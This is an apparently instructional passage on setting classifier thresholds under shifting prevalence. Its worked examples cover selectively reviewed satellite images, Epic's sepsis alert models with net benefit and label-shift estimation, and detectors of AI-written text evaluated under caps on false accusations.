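
That figure would be right if the experts had reviewed random samples of the waves and of the empty images, with only the ratio between them distorted. But if they reviewed every flagged image and only a few of the rejected ones, the precision of 0.794 would already be right for the whole stream, because precision depends only on the flagged images. The high share of waves would merely show that few rejected images had been reviewed, and converting to 5% would be a mistake.

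Neither assumption fits the real queue, because the experts review images in order of model confidence and never see many of the weaker flags. Weaker flags are more often wrong, so Pinelo and colleagues think that 0.794 is too high for the full stream, though the data do not show by how much.

Recall has a similar problem. If a classifier flags 80 of 100 waves and the experts review only flagged images, the reviewed pool contains 80 waves, and the classifier's measured recall is 100%. Waves that one model missed can enter the pool if another model flags them, but waves that every model missed stay out. The 34 waves that no model could find in the development data are therefore a minimum count of the waves that every model missed.

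The 5% prevalence estimate also comes from the reviewed images. If experts mostly review images that are likely to show waves, the true rate may be lower. At 2%, the new model's precision on the sealed test would be 0.83 instead of 0.93.

Statisticians can correct for selective reviewing if they know each image's chance of being selected. If the experts reviewed every image with a high score and a random one in a hundred of the others, each reviewed image from the second group would count a hundred times. The method fails if some images had no chance of review, because there is nothing to weight. Pinelo and colleagues say this is why the live results cannot be extrapolated to the full stream. Their review queue follows a fixed rule based on confidence, so the images it leaves out had no chance of review, and no later calculation can correct for that.

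They recommend adding randomness to future reviews, for example by having experts spend most of their time on the highest-scoring images and the rest on images picked at random. The service expects to receive about 4,000 images a day once all the satellites are working. If experts checked 40 of them at random each day, they would review 1,200 images in a month, about 60 of them with waves. That would be enough to measure a prevalence of 5% to within about 1.2 percentage points, but a recall of 0.80 only to within about 10 percentage points.

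## Sepsis alarms: one threshold where sepsis is more or less common

Hundreds of US hospitals have used the same sepsis alarm, though the share of patients with sepsis differs between them. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment makes survival more likely. In 2018 Epic Systems, a company that sells software for electronic patient records, released a model that scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The hospital picks a score, and the software alerts a nurse or doctor when a patient reaches it. Across the 34 prediction studies in *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, a 2026 review, the share of patients with sepsis ranged from 0.15% to 50%.

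### A score of 6 in Michigan

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system in 2018 and 2019. They counted a stay as flagged if the model's score ever reached 6.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
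| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |

Sepsis prevalence was 6.6%, recall 0.33, the false-positive rate 0.17 and precision 0.12. The AUC was 0.63, far below what Epic had reported. Doctors had also recognised many of the 843 flagged sepsis cases themselves. Only 183 of those patients had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 alerts.

Epic disputed the study. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that, according to the company, the right threshold depends on who receives the alert, with a low one suiting a rapid response team and a higher one suiting the doctors and nurses on the ward. The right threshold for any classifier depends on who uses its output, but with an AUC of 0.63, every threshold gives a poor trade-off between missed cases and false alarms.

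If other hospitals copy the threshold of 6 and label shift holds, recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, and the odds identity gives each hospital's precision.

| Sepsis prevalence | Precision | False alarms per case caught | Sepsis among unflagged patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5.6% | 16.7 | 2.4% |
| 6.6% (Michigan) | 12.1% | 7.3 | 5.4% |
| 12% | 20.9% | 3.8 | 9.9% |

### Net benefit

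Whether 17 false alarms per case are too many depends on how much harm a needless alert does. Vickers and Elkin proposed a measure for this in 2006. The hospital first chooses a threshold probability t, the risk of sepsis at which its staff would be indifferent between checking a patient and leaving the patient alone. Staff who would check ten patients to find one case have a t of 10%. They accept nine needless checks per case, so each needless check counts as 1/9 of a case found. In general it counts as t/(1 − t), the same exchange rate as in the cost-based thresholds for card fraud. Among n patients,

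**net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)**

In Michigan, the threshold of 6 gave 21.9 true positives and 159.4 false positives per 1,000 stays. At t = 10%, the net benefit is 21.9 − 159.4/9 = 4.2 per 1,000 stays, equivalent to finding 4.2 extra cases with no false alarms. At t = 15%, a false alarm counts as 0.176 of a case and the net benefit is −6.2, so the staff would be better off without the alerts.

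The formula is positive when true positives / false positives is greater than t/(1 − t). These are the odds of precision and of t, so an alert rule does good only if its precision exceeds the threshold probability t. In Michigan the limit is 12.1%.

The useful range of t also has a lower limit, because staff could check everyone instead. That beats the alerts when the unflagged patients' risk of sepsis is above t. In Michigan 5.4% of unflagged patients had sepsis, so at a t of 5% checking everyone has a net benefit of 17.2 per 1,000 stays, compared with 13.5 for the alerts. The threshold of 6 was therefore useful only to staff whose t was between 5.4% and 12.1%. The useful range would be 2.4% to 5.6% at 3% prevalence and 9.9% to 20.9% at 12%. Compared with checking no one, staff with a t of 10% who used the alerts would lose the equivalent of 8.5 cases per 1,000 stays at 3% prevalence and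 gain the equivalent of 23 at 12%, where checking everyone would do almost as well.

A decision curve plots net benefit against t, next to a line for checking everyone and a flat line at zero for checking no one. If the scores are calibrated, the alert threshold at each point is t. Some researchers divide net benefit by prevalence so that a perfect model scores 1.

Net benefit counts every true positive in full, even when doctors learned nothing new from the alert. If only the 183 patients who were treated late count as true positives, precision falls to 2.6%, and the alerts are worthwhile only for staff who would accept about 37 needless alerts for each of these patients.

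### The redesigned model

Epic released a second version in 2022, which uses boosted decision trees that a hospital can train on its own records. The original was a logistic regression that was the same in every hospital. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still ran the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, after each system had tuned it on local data. They set each system's threshold to reach a recall of 0.60. The last column of the table can be calculated from the others.

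| Health system | Sepsis | Score needed | False-positive rate | Precision | Sepsis among unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 17% | 13% | 2.0% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 29 | 12% | 26% | 3.0% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 3.5% | 37 | 6% | 25% | 1.5% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 1.8% | 35 | 4% | 20% | 0.8% |

The useful range is now much wider, from 2% to 13% in Michigan and from 3% to 26% in Oregon. The old model, running silently on the same patients, had a precision of only 7% to 14% at the same recall. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranges from a score of 14 to 37 across hospitals, so a hospital could not have copied its threshold from another.

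The recall of 0.60 excludes patients who met the sepsis criteria before the model could give a reliable score. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available. In Michigan, the excluded patients were 30% of all sepsis cases, and counting them as missed lowers recall there from 0.60 to 0.42.

Precision also depends on what an alert is supposed to predict. The table shows the share of flagged patients who went on to develop sepsis during the visit. The share of high scores followed by sepsis within 12 hours is only 3% to 5%, or 21 to 35 alerts per case. Such an alert may justify adding a patient to a watch list, but a doctor whose t is 10% should not interrupt other work for it. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces their number but, as Wong and colleagues point out, does not make them more accurate.

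Two other tests from 2026 found similar precision. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 3.3% of patients had sepsis, and a threshold of 25 gave a recall of 0.62 and a precision of 14.5%. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) covered 198,494 visits to nine hospitals around Boston, where 2.9% of patients had sepsis. A threshold of 9 gave a recall of 0.82, a false-positive rate of 0.19 and a precision of 11.4%. The model's decision curves showed a net benefit only at low threshold probabilities, and no score threshold gave a precision above 50%.

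They chose the score of 9 because it best balanced sensitivity and specificity. The usual form of this rule maximises recall minus the false-positive rate, which sets how many false alarms a caught case is worth without anyone choosing that number. One more case caught raises recall by 1/5,832, and one more false alarm raises the false-positive rate by 1/192,662, so a caught case is worth 33 false alarms. That is a t of 2.9%, exactly the prevalence. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, 10% had sepsis, and the same rule gave a threshold of 18 and implied only nine false alarms per case, although the harm of a false alarm had not changed.

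### When the prevalence is uncertain

A hospital that buys a model may know its own sepsis rate only roughly. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) proposes setting a lower and an upper bound on prevalence and averaging performance over that range, weighting each kind of error by how serious it is. The measure corrects the model's scores for each prevalence before applying the threshold. Its version of net benefit rewards true negatives instead of penalising false positives. At prevalence π and threshold t, this adds (1 − π) × t/(1 − t) to every model's result, so the models' ranking at any one prevalence stays the same. The average over the whole range is an adjusted form of the log score, a standard measure of how good probabilities are.

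The range also shows where the scores have to be accurate. At a known prevalence and a fixed t, a model only has to identify correctly which patients are above t. Suppose a hospital with a t of 10% uses a model calibrated at Michigan's 6.6%, and its own prevalence lies somewhere between 3% and 12%. After prior correction, the threshold on the original scores could lie between 5.5% and 20%, so the model needs good calibration only across that band. Uncertainty about the relative harm of missed cases and false alarms also widens the band, because halving the odds of t moves the threshold as far as doubling the prevalence odds.

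Average net benefit can be positive even when some hospitals have a loss. If Michigan's rule of alerting at a score of 6 were used at hospitals with prevalences spread evenly between 3% and 12%, the average net benefit at a t of 10% would be 7.2 per 1,000 stays. But net benefit would be negative at every hospital with a prevalence below 5.4%, roughly a quarter of them. If t also varied evenly between 5% and 20%, the average would fall to 1.8. People who use decision curves have avoided summing them into one number when two models' curves cross, which is sensible for a single hospital. An average is more useful to a vendor or regulator choosing one model for many sites.

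### Estimating prevalence without labels

A hospital can narrow the range by estimating its sepsis rate from the model's scores alone. The two-class method in the opening section used the share of flagged items. Saerens and colleagues published a method in 2002 that uses all the scores. It is a form of expectation-maximisation, which alternates between guessing the hidden labels and updating an estimate from the guesses. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2020) describes and tests the 2002 method.

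Suppose a model gives only three scores, which are calibrated at an old hospital where 5% of patients have sepsis. A new hospital with no labels runs the model on 10,000 patients.

| Group | Score | Share of septic patients | Share of other patients | Patients at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.345 | 50% | 5% | 1,040 |
| Medium | 0.095 | 30% | 15% | 1,680 |
| Low | 0.013 | 20% | 80% | 7,280 |

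The method needs only the scores, the last column and the old prevalence. It works as follows.

1. Start with the old prevalence, 5%.
2. Apply prior correction to every score, moving it from the old prevalence to the current estimate.
3. Average the corrected scores over all the new patients. The average is the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

| Round | Estimate at start | High | Medium | Low | New estimate |
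|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 0.345 | 0.095 | 0.013 | 6.1% |
| 2 | 6.1% | 0.395 | 0.116 | 0.016 | 7.2% |
| 3 | 7.2% | 0.438 | 0.135 | 0.019 | 8.2% |
| 10 | 11.3% | 0.560 | 0.203 | 0.031 | 11.5% |
| 20 | 12.0% | 0.577 | 0.214 | 0.033 | 12.0% |

The first average is too low because the old scores are based on sepsis being rare. Each round corrects part of this error, and the estimate settles at 12%, the prevalence that produced these counts. Alexandari and colleagues prove that the likelihood has a single peak, so the method cannot get stuck at a wrong local peak. The final round also gives the corrected scores.

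The confusion-matrix method of Lipton and colleagues, which the opening section used in its simplest form, starts from labelled data at the old hospital. If only the high group is flagged, 2.5% of the old patients were flagged and septic, and 4.75% were flagged and not septic. Among the unflagged, 2.5% were septic and 90.25% were not. Let a be the factor by which septic patients have become more common and b the factor for the others. At the new hospital, 10.4% of patients are flagged and 89.6% are not, so

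0.025a + 0.0475b = 0.104

0.025a + 0.9025b = 0.896

The solution is a = 2.4 and b = 0.926, and 2.4 × 5% is again 12%. With more classes, there are more equations and a larger matrix to invert.

### Two methods with different weak points

Expectation-maximisation treats the scores as true probabilities, so the model has to be well calibrated first. Suppose the model in the example doubles the odds of every score and runs at a hospital with the same 5% prevalence as before. The method would estimate a prevalence of 30%. As a partial remedy, Alexandari and colleagues suggest starting from the model's average score on the old patients instead of the true 5%. The biased scores average 8.4%, so the estimate stays at 8.4% and the hospital correctly concludes that nothing has changed. But if prevalence rose to 12%, the method would still overestimate it, at about 16%.

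The doubled odds would not affect the confusion-matrix method, because it uses measured rates of how often the model flags patients with and without sepsis. The method works only if those rates stay the same at the new hospital. It also ignores how far each score is from the threshold, although a variant averages the scores themselves.

Alexandari and colleagues compared the methods in 2020 on handwritten digits, small photographs and images of the eye. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) repeated part of the comparison and added a method of its own. The table gives the squared error, in thousandths, of the estimated change in class shares after the most extreme shifts on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The two studies used different networks and sample sizes, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

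| Study and scores | Confusion matrix, regularised | Expectation-maximisation | Incremental update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, uncalibrated | 0.90 | 7.95 | |
| 2020, calibrated | 0.91 | 0.20 | |
| 2026, uncalibrated | 2.60 | 10.4 | 9.41 |
| 2026, calibrated | 2.81 | 1.03 | 0.96 |

The confusion matrix does much better than expectation-maximisation on uncalibrated scores, but expectation-maximisation does better after calibration. The kind of calibration matters. Temperature scaling, a popular method that only stretches or squeezes the scores, left the 2020 error at 6.93, while the methods that worked also shift each class's scores up or down. For two classes, the simplest of these is Platt scaling on the log odds, which was also the safest choice after undersampling.

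The incremental method of Zhang and colleagues first counts how many of the model's most confident predictions fall in each class. It then takes the remaining items in order of confidence, corrects each score using the class shares so far, and adds the item's most likely class to the count. On both datasets, it had the lowest error in both well-calibrated settings they tested. It looks unsuitable for sepsis, though, because if no patient's risk exceeds 50%, the most likely class is always "no sepsis" and the method would estimate a prevalence of zero.

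All these experiments create the shift by resampling a labelled test set, so label shift holds by construction. They show which estimator works best when label shift holds, but not whether it holds in hospitals.

### Testing the assumption

Label shift leaves the AUC unchanged. Tasche (2025) uses this as a test in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*. If the AUC differs between two populations by more than chance allows, label shift cannot explain the difference between the populations.

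The sepsis model fails the test. In 2023 Lyons and colleagues measured its performance at nine hospitals on more than 800,000 patient visits. According to a University of Michigan web summary, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse where sepsis, multiple illnesses and cancer were more common. In the 2026 four-system study, the original model was identical everywhere, but its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, with margins of error of about 0.01.

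The Boston data show the same pattern within one health system. Emergency department nurses sort patients by urgency on arrival, and Dutta and colleagues report the AUC for each urgency level.

| Urgency on arrival | Sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 18.2% | 0.74 |
| Emergent | 5.0% | 0.86 |
| Urgent | 1.8% | 0.88 |
| Less urgent | 0.1% | 0.95 |

Dutta and colleagues explain that the sickest patients all have abnormal readings, so those with sepsis stand out less. A hospital with many severe cases differs from a quiet one in the readings of its patients without sepsis, as well as in the share of patients who have it.

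Flagging a patient if any score during the stay reaches the threshold may add to the problem, because a longer stay offers more chances of a false alarm. In the four-system study, the differences between sites correspond to differences in the number of scores per patient.

| Health system | AUC | Median scores per patient | False-positive rate at 60% recall | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department |
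|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 93 | 17% | 39% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 83 | 12% | 44% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 16 | 6% | 72% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 11 | 4% | 60% |

If each score had an independent 0.2% chance of a false alarm, 93 scores would give a false-positive rate of 17% and 11 scores a rate of 2%. But scores taken 15 minutes apart are far from independent, and four sites are weak evidence. Wong and colleagues favour another explanation, that the model is better at spotting infections patients already have on arrival than those they catch in hospital. Whatever the cause, the odds identity fails between these sites. Applied to MetroHealth's results, it gives a precision of 37% at Michigan's sepsis rate, but the measured precision was 13%.

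An estimate of prevalence can be just as wrong. In the three-group example, suppose sepsis stays at 5% but the patients without sepsis are sicker, so that 10% of them score high, 20% medium and 70% low. Expectation-maximisation would then estimate prevalence at 18%, wrongly suggesting an outbreak. The corrected score of the high group would be 0.69, although only 21% of its patients have sepsis.

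The AUC test needs labels from the new hospital, but a rougher check does not. Under label shift, the confusion-matrix method should estimate the same prevalence whichever threshold it uses. In the original example, it estimates 12% whether the alarm flags only the high group or both the high and medium groups. With the sicker patients, the two thresholds give 16% and 21%. A difference too large to be sampling error rules out label shift, but matching estimates do not prove it.

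The formula can give an impossible prevalence. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested the original model at a threshold score of 6 in two county emergency departments. They found a recall of 0.147, a false-positive rate of 0.047 and a precision of 7.6%, which together mean that about 5% of patients reached the threshold. With that 5% and Michigan's rates, the formula gives a sepsis prevalence of about −75%. The county study looked only six hours ahead, which may explain part of the gap. But under Michigan's rates at least 17% of patients would be flagged, so an operator who saw only 5% flagged would know at once not to rely on those rates.

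### Local labels, recalibration and retraining

If label shift doesn't hold, knowing the exact sepsis rate isn't enough to correct the probabilities. Tasche shows that many different adjustments bring the average score to a known prevalence. For example, to go from 3% to 6%, a hospital could double every probability, which turns 0.30 into 0.60 and 0.60 into an impossible 1.20. Or it could roughly double the odds, which gives probabilities of 0.47 and 0.76. The hospital needs labels to find out which adjustment is closer to the truth.

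The first use of local labels is to set the threshold. To measure a recall of 0.60 to within 5 percentage points, a hospital needs about 370 sepsis cases. At the rates in the four-system study, Michigan would collect them in about five weeks and MetroHealth in eleven. The two smallest hospitals in the Boston group had 102 cases between them in five and a half months, so even together they would need about 20 months. Small hospitals may have to pool data with similar hospitals.

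If the ranking holds up locally but the scores do not match the observed risks, the next step is to recalibrate. This needs far less data than training a model, and the evidence favours using labelled data over label-free estimates. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) applied expectation-maximisation, a label-free method, to Jev, a commercial model that gives probabilities for a list of options. Under simulated shifts, this cut the calibration error by 2.7 percentage points on financial news and 1.8 on hate speech, the two tasks with the largest initial error. Recalibrating on labelled data cut it much further, even though the experiment was designed so that label shift held, which should have favoured the label-free method.

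Recalibration leaves the order of the patients almost unchanged, so a hospital with a low local AUC has to retrain the model. In Boston, Dutta and colleagues trained the second version on about 250,000 local visits and got an AUC of 0.89, slightly above the 0.84 to 0.88 that Epic had measured at its own development sites, although models usually do worse at a new hospital. In the other study, AUCs still ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across four health systems that had all trained the model locally. Because all four had done so, we cannot tell from that study how much of the improvement over the original came from local training and how much from the new design.

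Hospitals use several definitions of sepsis. On the same Boston visits, 2.9% of patients had sepsis by the definition common in research (AUC 0.89), 2.0% by the one for public health surveillance (AUC 0.85) and 1.2% by one based on hospital quality reporting (AUC 0.94). Two hospitals that use different definitions could find different AUCs for identical patients, so anyone running the AUC test has to settle on one definition first.

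Alerts can also change the labels. The research definition counts a patient as septic only if doctors ordered a culture and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt them to do both. A false alarm can then be counted as a sepsis case, making the model look better than it is. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the new model went live, which is somewhat reassuring. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by recording the scores for more than five months without showing them to anyone, and a hospital can do the same before it turns on the alerts.

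## Detecting AI-written text: limiting false accusations

Many universities and publishers use software that scores a text for signs of AI writing. AI-written text is the positive class, so a false positive is a human-written text flagged as AI, which can lead to an accusation against an honest writer. Universities rarely learn for certain who wrote an essay, whereas hospitals usually find out which patients had sepsis. Johnston (2026), in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, reports on writers who say that editors wrongly accused them and who still do not know what triggered the result.

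The share of text written by AI is unknown and changes quickly. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran a commercial detector, GPTZero, on nearly 7,500 applications to a US master's programme. It flagged at least one essay from about 1% of applicants before ChatGPT, 22% in 2023, 45% in 2024 and 56% in 2025. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that the share of web pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text rose from near zero before 2022 to about 24% in August 2026. A threshold chosen for F1 or for a precision floor would have needed resetting every year, which requires labelled data that nobody has.

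### The Neyman-Pearson approach

Instead, an institution can cap the share of human texts that it flags and catch as much AI writing as the cap allows. This is the Neyman-Pearson approach, which takes its name from two statisticians who used the same idea to test hypotheses. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, adapt it to any classifier that gives scores. Writing α for the cap, the goal is

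**highest recall, subject to false-positive rate ≤ α**

The best choice is therefore the lowest threshold that respects the cap.

Suppose the scores of human texts follow a bell curve centred on 0 and those of AI-written texts follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Capping the share of human texts flagged at 5% gives a threshold of 1.65 and a recall of 0.64. If the two kinds of text were equally common and the institution wanted the fewest errors overall, it would choose a threshold of 1 and flag 16% of human texts. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) shows that when positives become twice as common as negatives, the fewest-errors threshold drops to 0.65 and the false-positive rate rises to 25.7%, while the capped threshold stays the same. Under the fewest-errors rule, an honest student's risk of a false accusation would rise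 only because other students had started using AI.

### Choosing the threshold from human texts

The institution has only a sample of human-written texts, so it can only estimate the false-positive rate at any threshold. If it picks the threshold at which the sample's rate just meets the cap, the true rate may still exceed the cap. This happened in about half of the 1,000 datasets that Tong and colleagues simulated with a cap of 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the rate over several parts of the sample, did no better.

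Their remedy also requires the institution to decide how high a chance of exceeding the cap it will accept. This probability, δ, is commonly set at 5%.

1. Collect n human-written texts that the detector's developers did not use in training.
2. Score them and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. For each rank k, calculate the chance that a threshold at the k-th lowest score breaks the cap.
4. Take the lowest rank at which this chance is δ or less, and flag only texts that score above it.

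A score picked by its rank in a sorted sample is called an order statistic. The chance in step 3 is at most

**Σ C(n, j) × (1 − α)^j × α^(n − j), summed from j = k to j = n**

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j texts from n. The formula comes from comparing the chosen threshold with the ideal one, which exactly a share α of all human texts would exceed. Each sampled text falls below the ideal threshold with probability 1 − α. The chosen threshold is too low only if at least k of the n texts fell below the ideal one, and the sum is the binomial probability of that. It makes no assumption about the shape of the scores, and it uses no AI-written texts, which the institution needs only for measuring recall.

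The strictest version puts the threshold at the highest human score, so that k = n. The sum then shrinks to (1 − α)^n, and solving for n gives the smallest sample that can support a cap:

**n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)**

| Cap on the false-positive rate | Human texts needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Using the minimum sample size reduces recall, because the highest of 299 human scores is usually well above the ideal threshold. With a larger sample, the threshold can be lower because a few human texts are allowed to score above it. The next table shows the result for a 1% cap, with the typical recall for the two bell curves.

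| Human texts | Texts allowed above the threshold | Typical recall |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 83 | 0.35 |
| Unlimited | 1% of them | 0.37 |

### Detectors from 2023 to 2025

Early detectors flagged too many human-written texts to meet any reasonable cap on false accusations. One that OpenAI released in January 2023 caught 26% of AI-written texts and flagged 9% of human-written ones, according to the technology news site DIGIT. A flag therefore raised the odds that a text was AI-written by a factor of less than 3. OpenAI called the tool very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters and withdrew it within the year because of its low accuracy.

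In 2023, researchers ran seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native English writers, and the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of that writing. Goldbach (2026), in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, and Do (2026), in *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, both use this test to argue against relying on detectors today. The test is good evidence about the detectors of 2023, but current ones may perform differently. Isley and colleagues looked for the same bias in pre-ChatGPT essays by applicants to a competitive master's programme. They found no higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test, though these applicants probably write better English than many language learners.

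Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared detectors under "policy caps", which apply the Neyman-Pearson approach to choosing which detector to buy. Each vendor's scores have their own scale, so a threshold of 0.5 means something different for each product. Jabarian and Imas therefore fixed the false-positive rate, adjusted every detector's threshold to meet it, and compared how much AI writing each one caught. The human sample was 1,992 passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, novels and CVs. Four language models wrote matching passages, and the table gives recall on those by Claude Opus 4.

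| Detector | Cap 0.01% | Cap 0.5% | Cap 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 98% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Originality.ai | 49% | 77% | 86% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| RoBERTa (open source) | 0% | under 1% | under 1% |

GPTZero's recall drops from 97% to zero when the false positive rate is capped at 0.5%, because its scores cluster near 0 and 1. It flagged about 14 of the human-written passages, or 0.71%, at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so the only threshold that met the cap flagged no text.

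The false-positive caps in this study are looser than they appear, because Jabarian and Imas set each threshold on the same passages they used to measure the false-positive rate and let the observed rate reach the cap. At the 0.5% cap, Pangram could flag ten human passages, while the order-statistic rule would have allowed four. The sample is too small to test the 0.01% cap, since 0.01% of 1,992 passages is only a fifth of a passage. Pangram flagged one, which is five times the cap. Pangram's lead does not depend on these caps, because at a fixed threshold of 0.5 it flagged none of the human passages and missed only 1% to 3% of the AI-written ones.

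### Turnitin's threshold

Turnitin, whose detector many universities use, set its threshold to limit false accusations against students, aiming for a false-positive rate below 1%. According to the University of Kansas' *Why you should use caution with AI detectors*, the company would rather miss some suspicious material than accuse someone wrongly. The 1% target applies to whole documents in which the software marks at least 20% of the text as AI-written. Since July 2024, the report has shown an asterisk instead of any lower score, as the University of Melbourne's *Turnitin* guide explains. Texts with fewer than 300 words get no result, according to UW-Superior's *Canvas* guide.

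Turnitin checked its detector's false positive rate on 800,000 texts from before the GPT models, according to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023). A sample of that size measures a rate of 1% to within about 0.02 percentage points, so sampling error is negligible. The rate may still differ at a university whose students write differently from the people in the sample.

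Turnitin also publishes a sentence-level "false positive rate" of about 4%, which it explains as the chance that a highlighted sentence is human-written. This is 1 minus precision, not a false positive rate, so it would be higher at a school where few students use AI.

### What zero errors show

Recent tests often find no false positives at all. If a detector's true rate were 1%, it would still have a 13% chance of flagging none of 200 human texts. The formula for the smallest sample, solved for α, gives the highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence after zero errors in n texts:

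**upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n**

Several teams have tested versions of Pangram on text that is almost certainly human. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) used 200 texts from a public benchmark and reported a false-positive rate of zero. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used 306 abstracts of academic papers from 2013 to 2015. The research group Epoch AI used 495 passages by 99 well-known authors. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), one of whom works for Pangram, used 9,687 English texts in *Frontier models need only one text*. Visokay and colleagues used 20,100 web pages from before 2022.

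| Test of Pangram | Human texts | Flagged | Upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 | 0 | 1.5% |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 | 0 | 1.0% |
| Epoch AI | 495 | 0 | 0.6% |
| Desai and colleagues | 9,687 | 0 | 0.03% |
| Visokay and colleagues | 20,100 | 2 | 0.03% |

The smallest test cannot rule out a false positive rate above 1%, and even the largest cannot confirm that the rate is at most 0.01%. Two errors in 20,100 texts support the same upper limit on the rate as none in 9,687, so a result of zero errors is hard to interpret without the sample size. For the same reason, Desai and colleagues decline to rank Pangram above Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model that flagged one of the 9,687 texts when given a simple instruction. Both caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts.

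The limit also assumes that the texts are independent, but Epoch AI took five passages from each author and notes that these passages are not fully independent. If a detector's errors depended entirely on the author, the test would amount to 99 texts, and the upper limit would be 3%.

Recall is hard to estimate because it depends on how the text was generated. Epoch AI found that the detectors Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai caught nearly everything that language models wrote from a short, plain request. When a model first read five passages by a real author and imitated the style, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of the imitations overall, and about a quarter or more of the scientific writing.

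### How often a flag is right

The main objection to capping the false-positive rate is that a cap doesn't guarantee high precision, the share of flags that are correct, which is what a student facing a hearing cares about. Take a detector with a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 1%. If 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-written, it flags 90 of them and nine human ones, so 91% of flags are correct. If only ten are AI-written, the false-positive rate is still 1%, but the detector flags nine AI-written essays and about ten human ones, so only 48% of flags are correct.

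Even a 1% false positive rate produces many false flags when a detector checks many texts. Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026) cites a Washington State University memo estimating that a 1% rate on nearly 150,000 assignments in one term meant almost 1,500 false flags. This is an upper bound for that rate because it assumes that students wrote every assignment themselves. The university also found that a third of the AI cases that reached its hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended in "not responsible" because the detector was the only evidence. It has since cancelled its detector contract.

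The institution can promise each honest writer a cap on the false-positive rate, regardless of what other students do, but it cannot promise a level of precision, because precision would fall if more students stopped cheating.

The cap also gives a rough check on precision. False flags can make up at most a share α of all texts, so if the detector flags a share F of them,

**precision ≥ 1 − α / F**

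If the false-positive rate is capped at 1% and the detector flags 2% of essays, at least half the flags are right. If it flags only 1%, every flag could be wrong, and the institution should not act on any of them. In the admissions data, GPTZero flagged at most 0.3% of essays in any year before ChatGPT and 29.4% in 2025. If the false-positive rate did not change, at least 99% of the 2025 flags were right. This is an average, so the share of correct flags can be much lower for a group of students who rarely use AI.

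An institution that wants high precision even when AI use is rare can set a lower cap on the false-positive rate. If 1% of essays are AI-written and recall is 0.9, the odds identity gives a maximum false-positive rate of 0.048% for 95% precision. Showing that a classifier meets that cap takes about 6,300 human-written texts.

The cap on false flags should also apply per person, because students submit many texts. In the admissions data, where each applicant wrote at least five essays, GPTZero's loosest high-confidence setting flagged 0.8% of essays in 2020 but 4.0% of applicants, about the share expected from five independent chances. If flags are independent, a 1% rate per essay would give an honest student a 33% chance of at least one false flag over 40 essays. Keeping that chance to 1% requires a rate of 0.025% per essay, and verifying that rate takes almost 12,000 human texts.

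### When the cap fails

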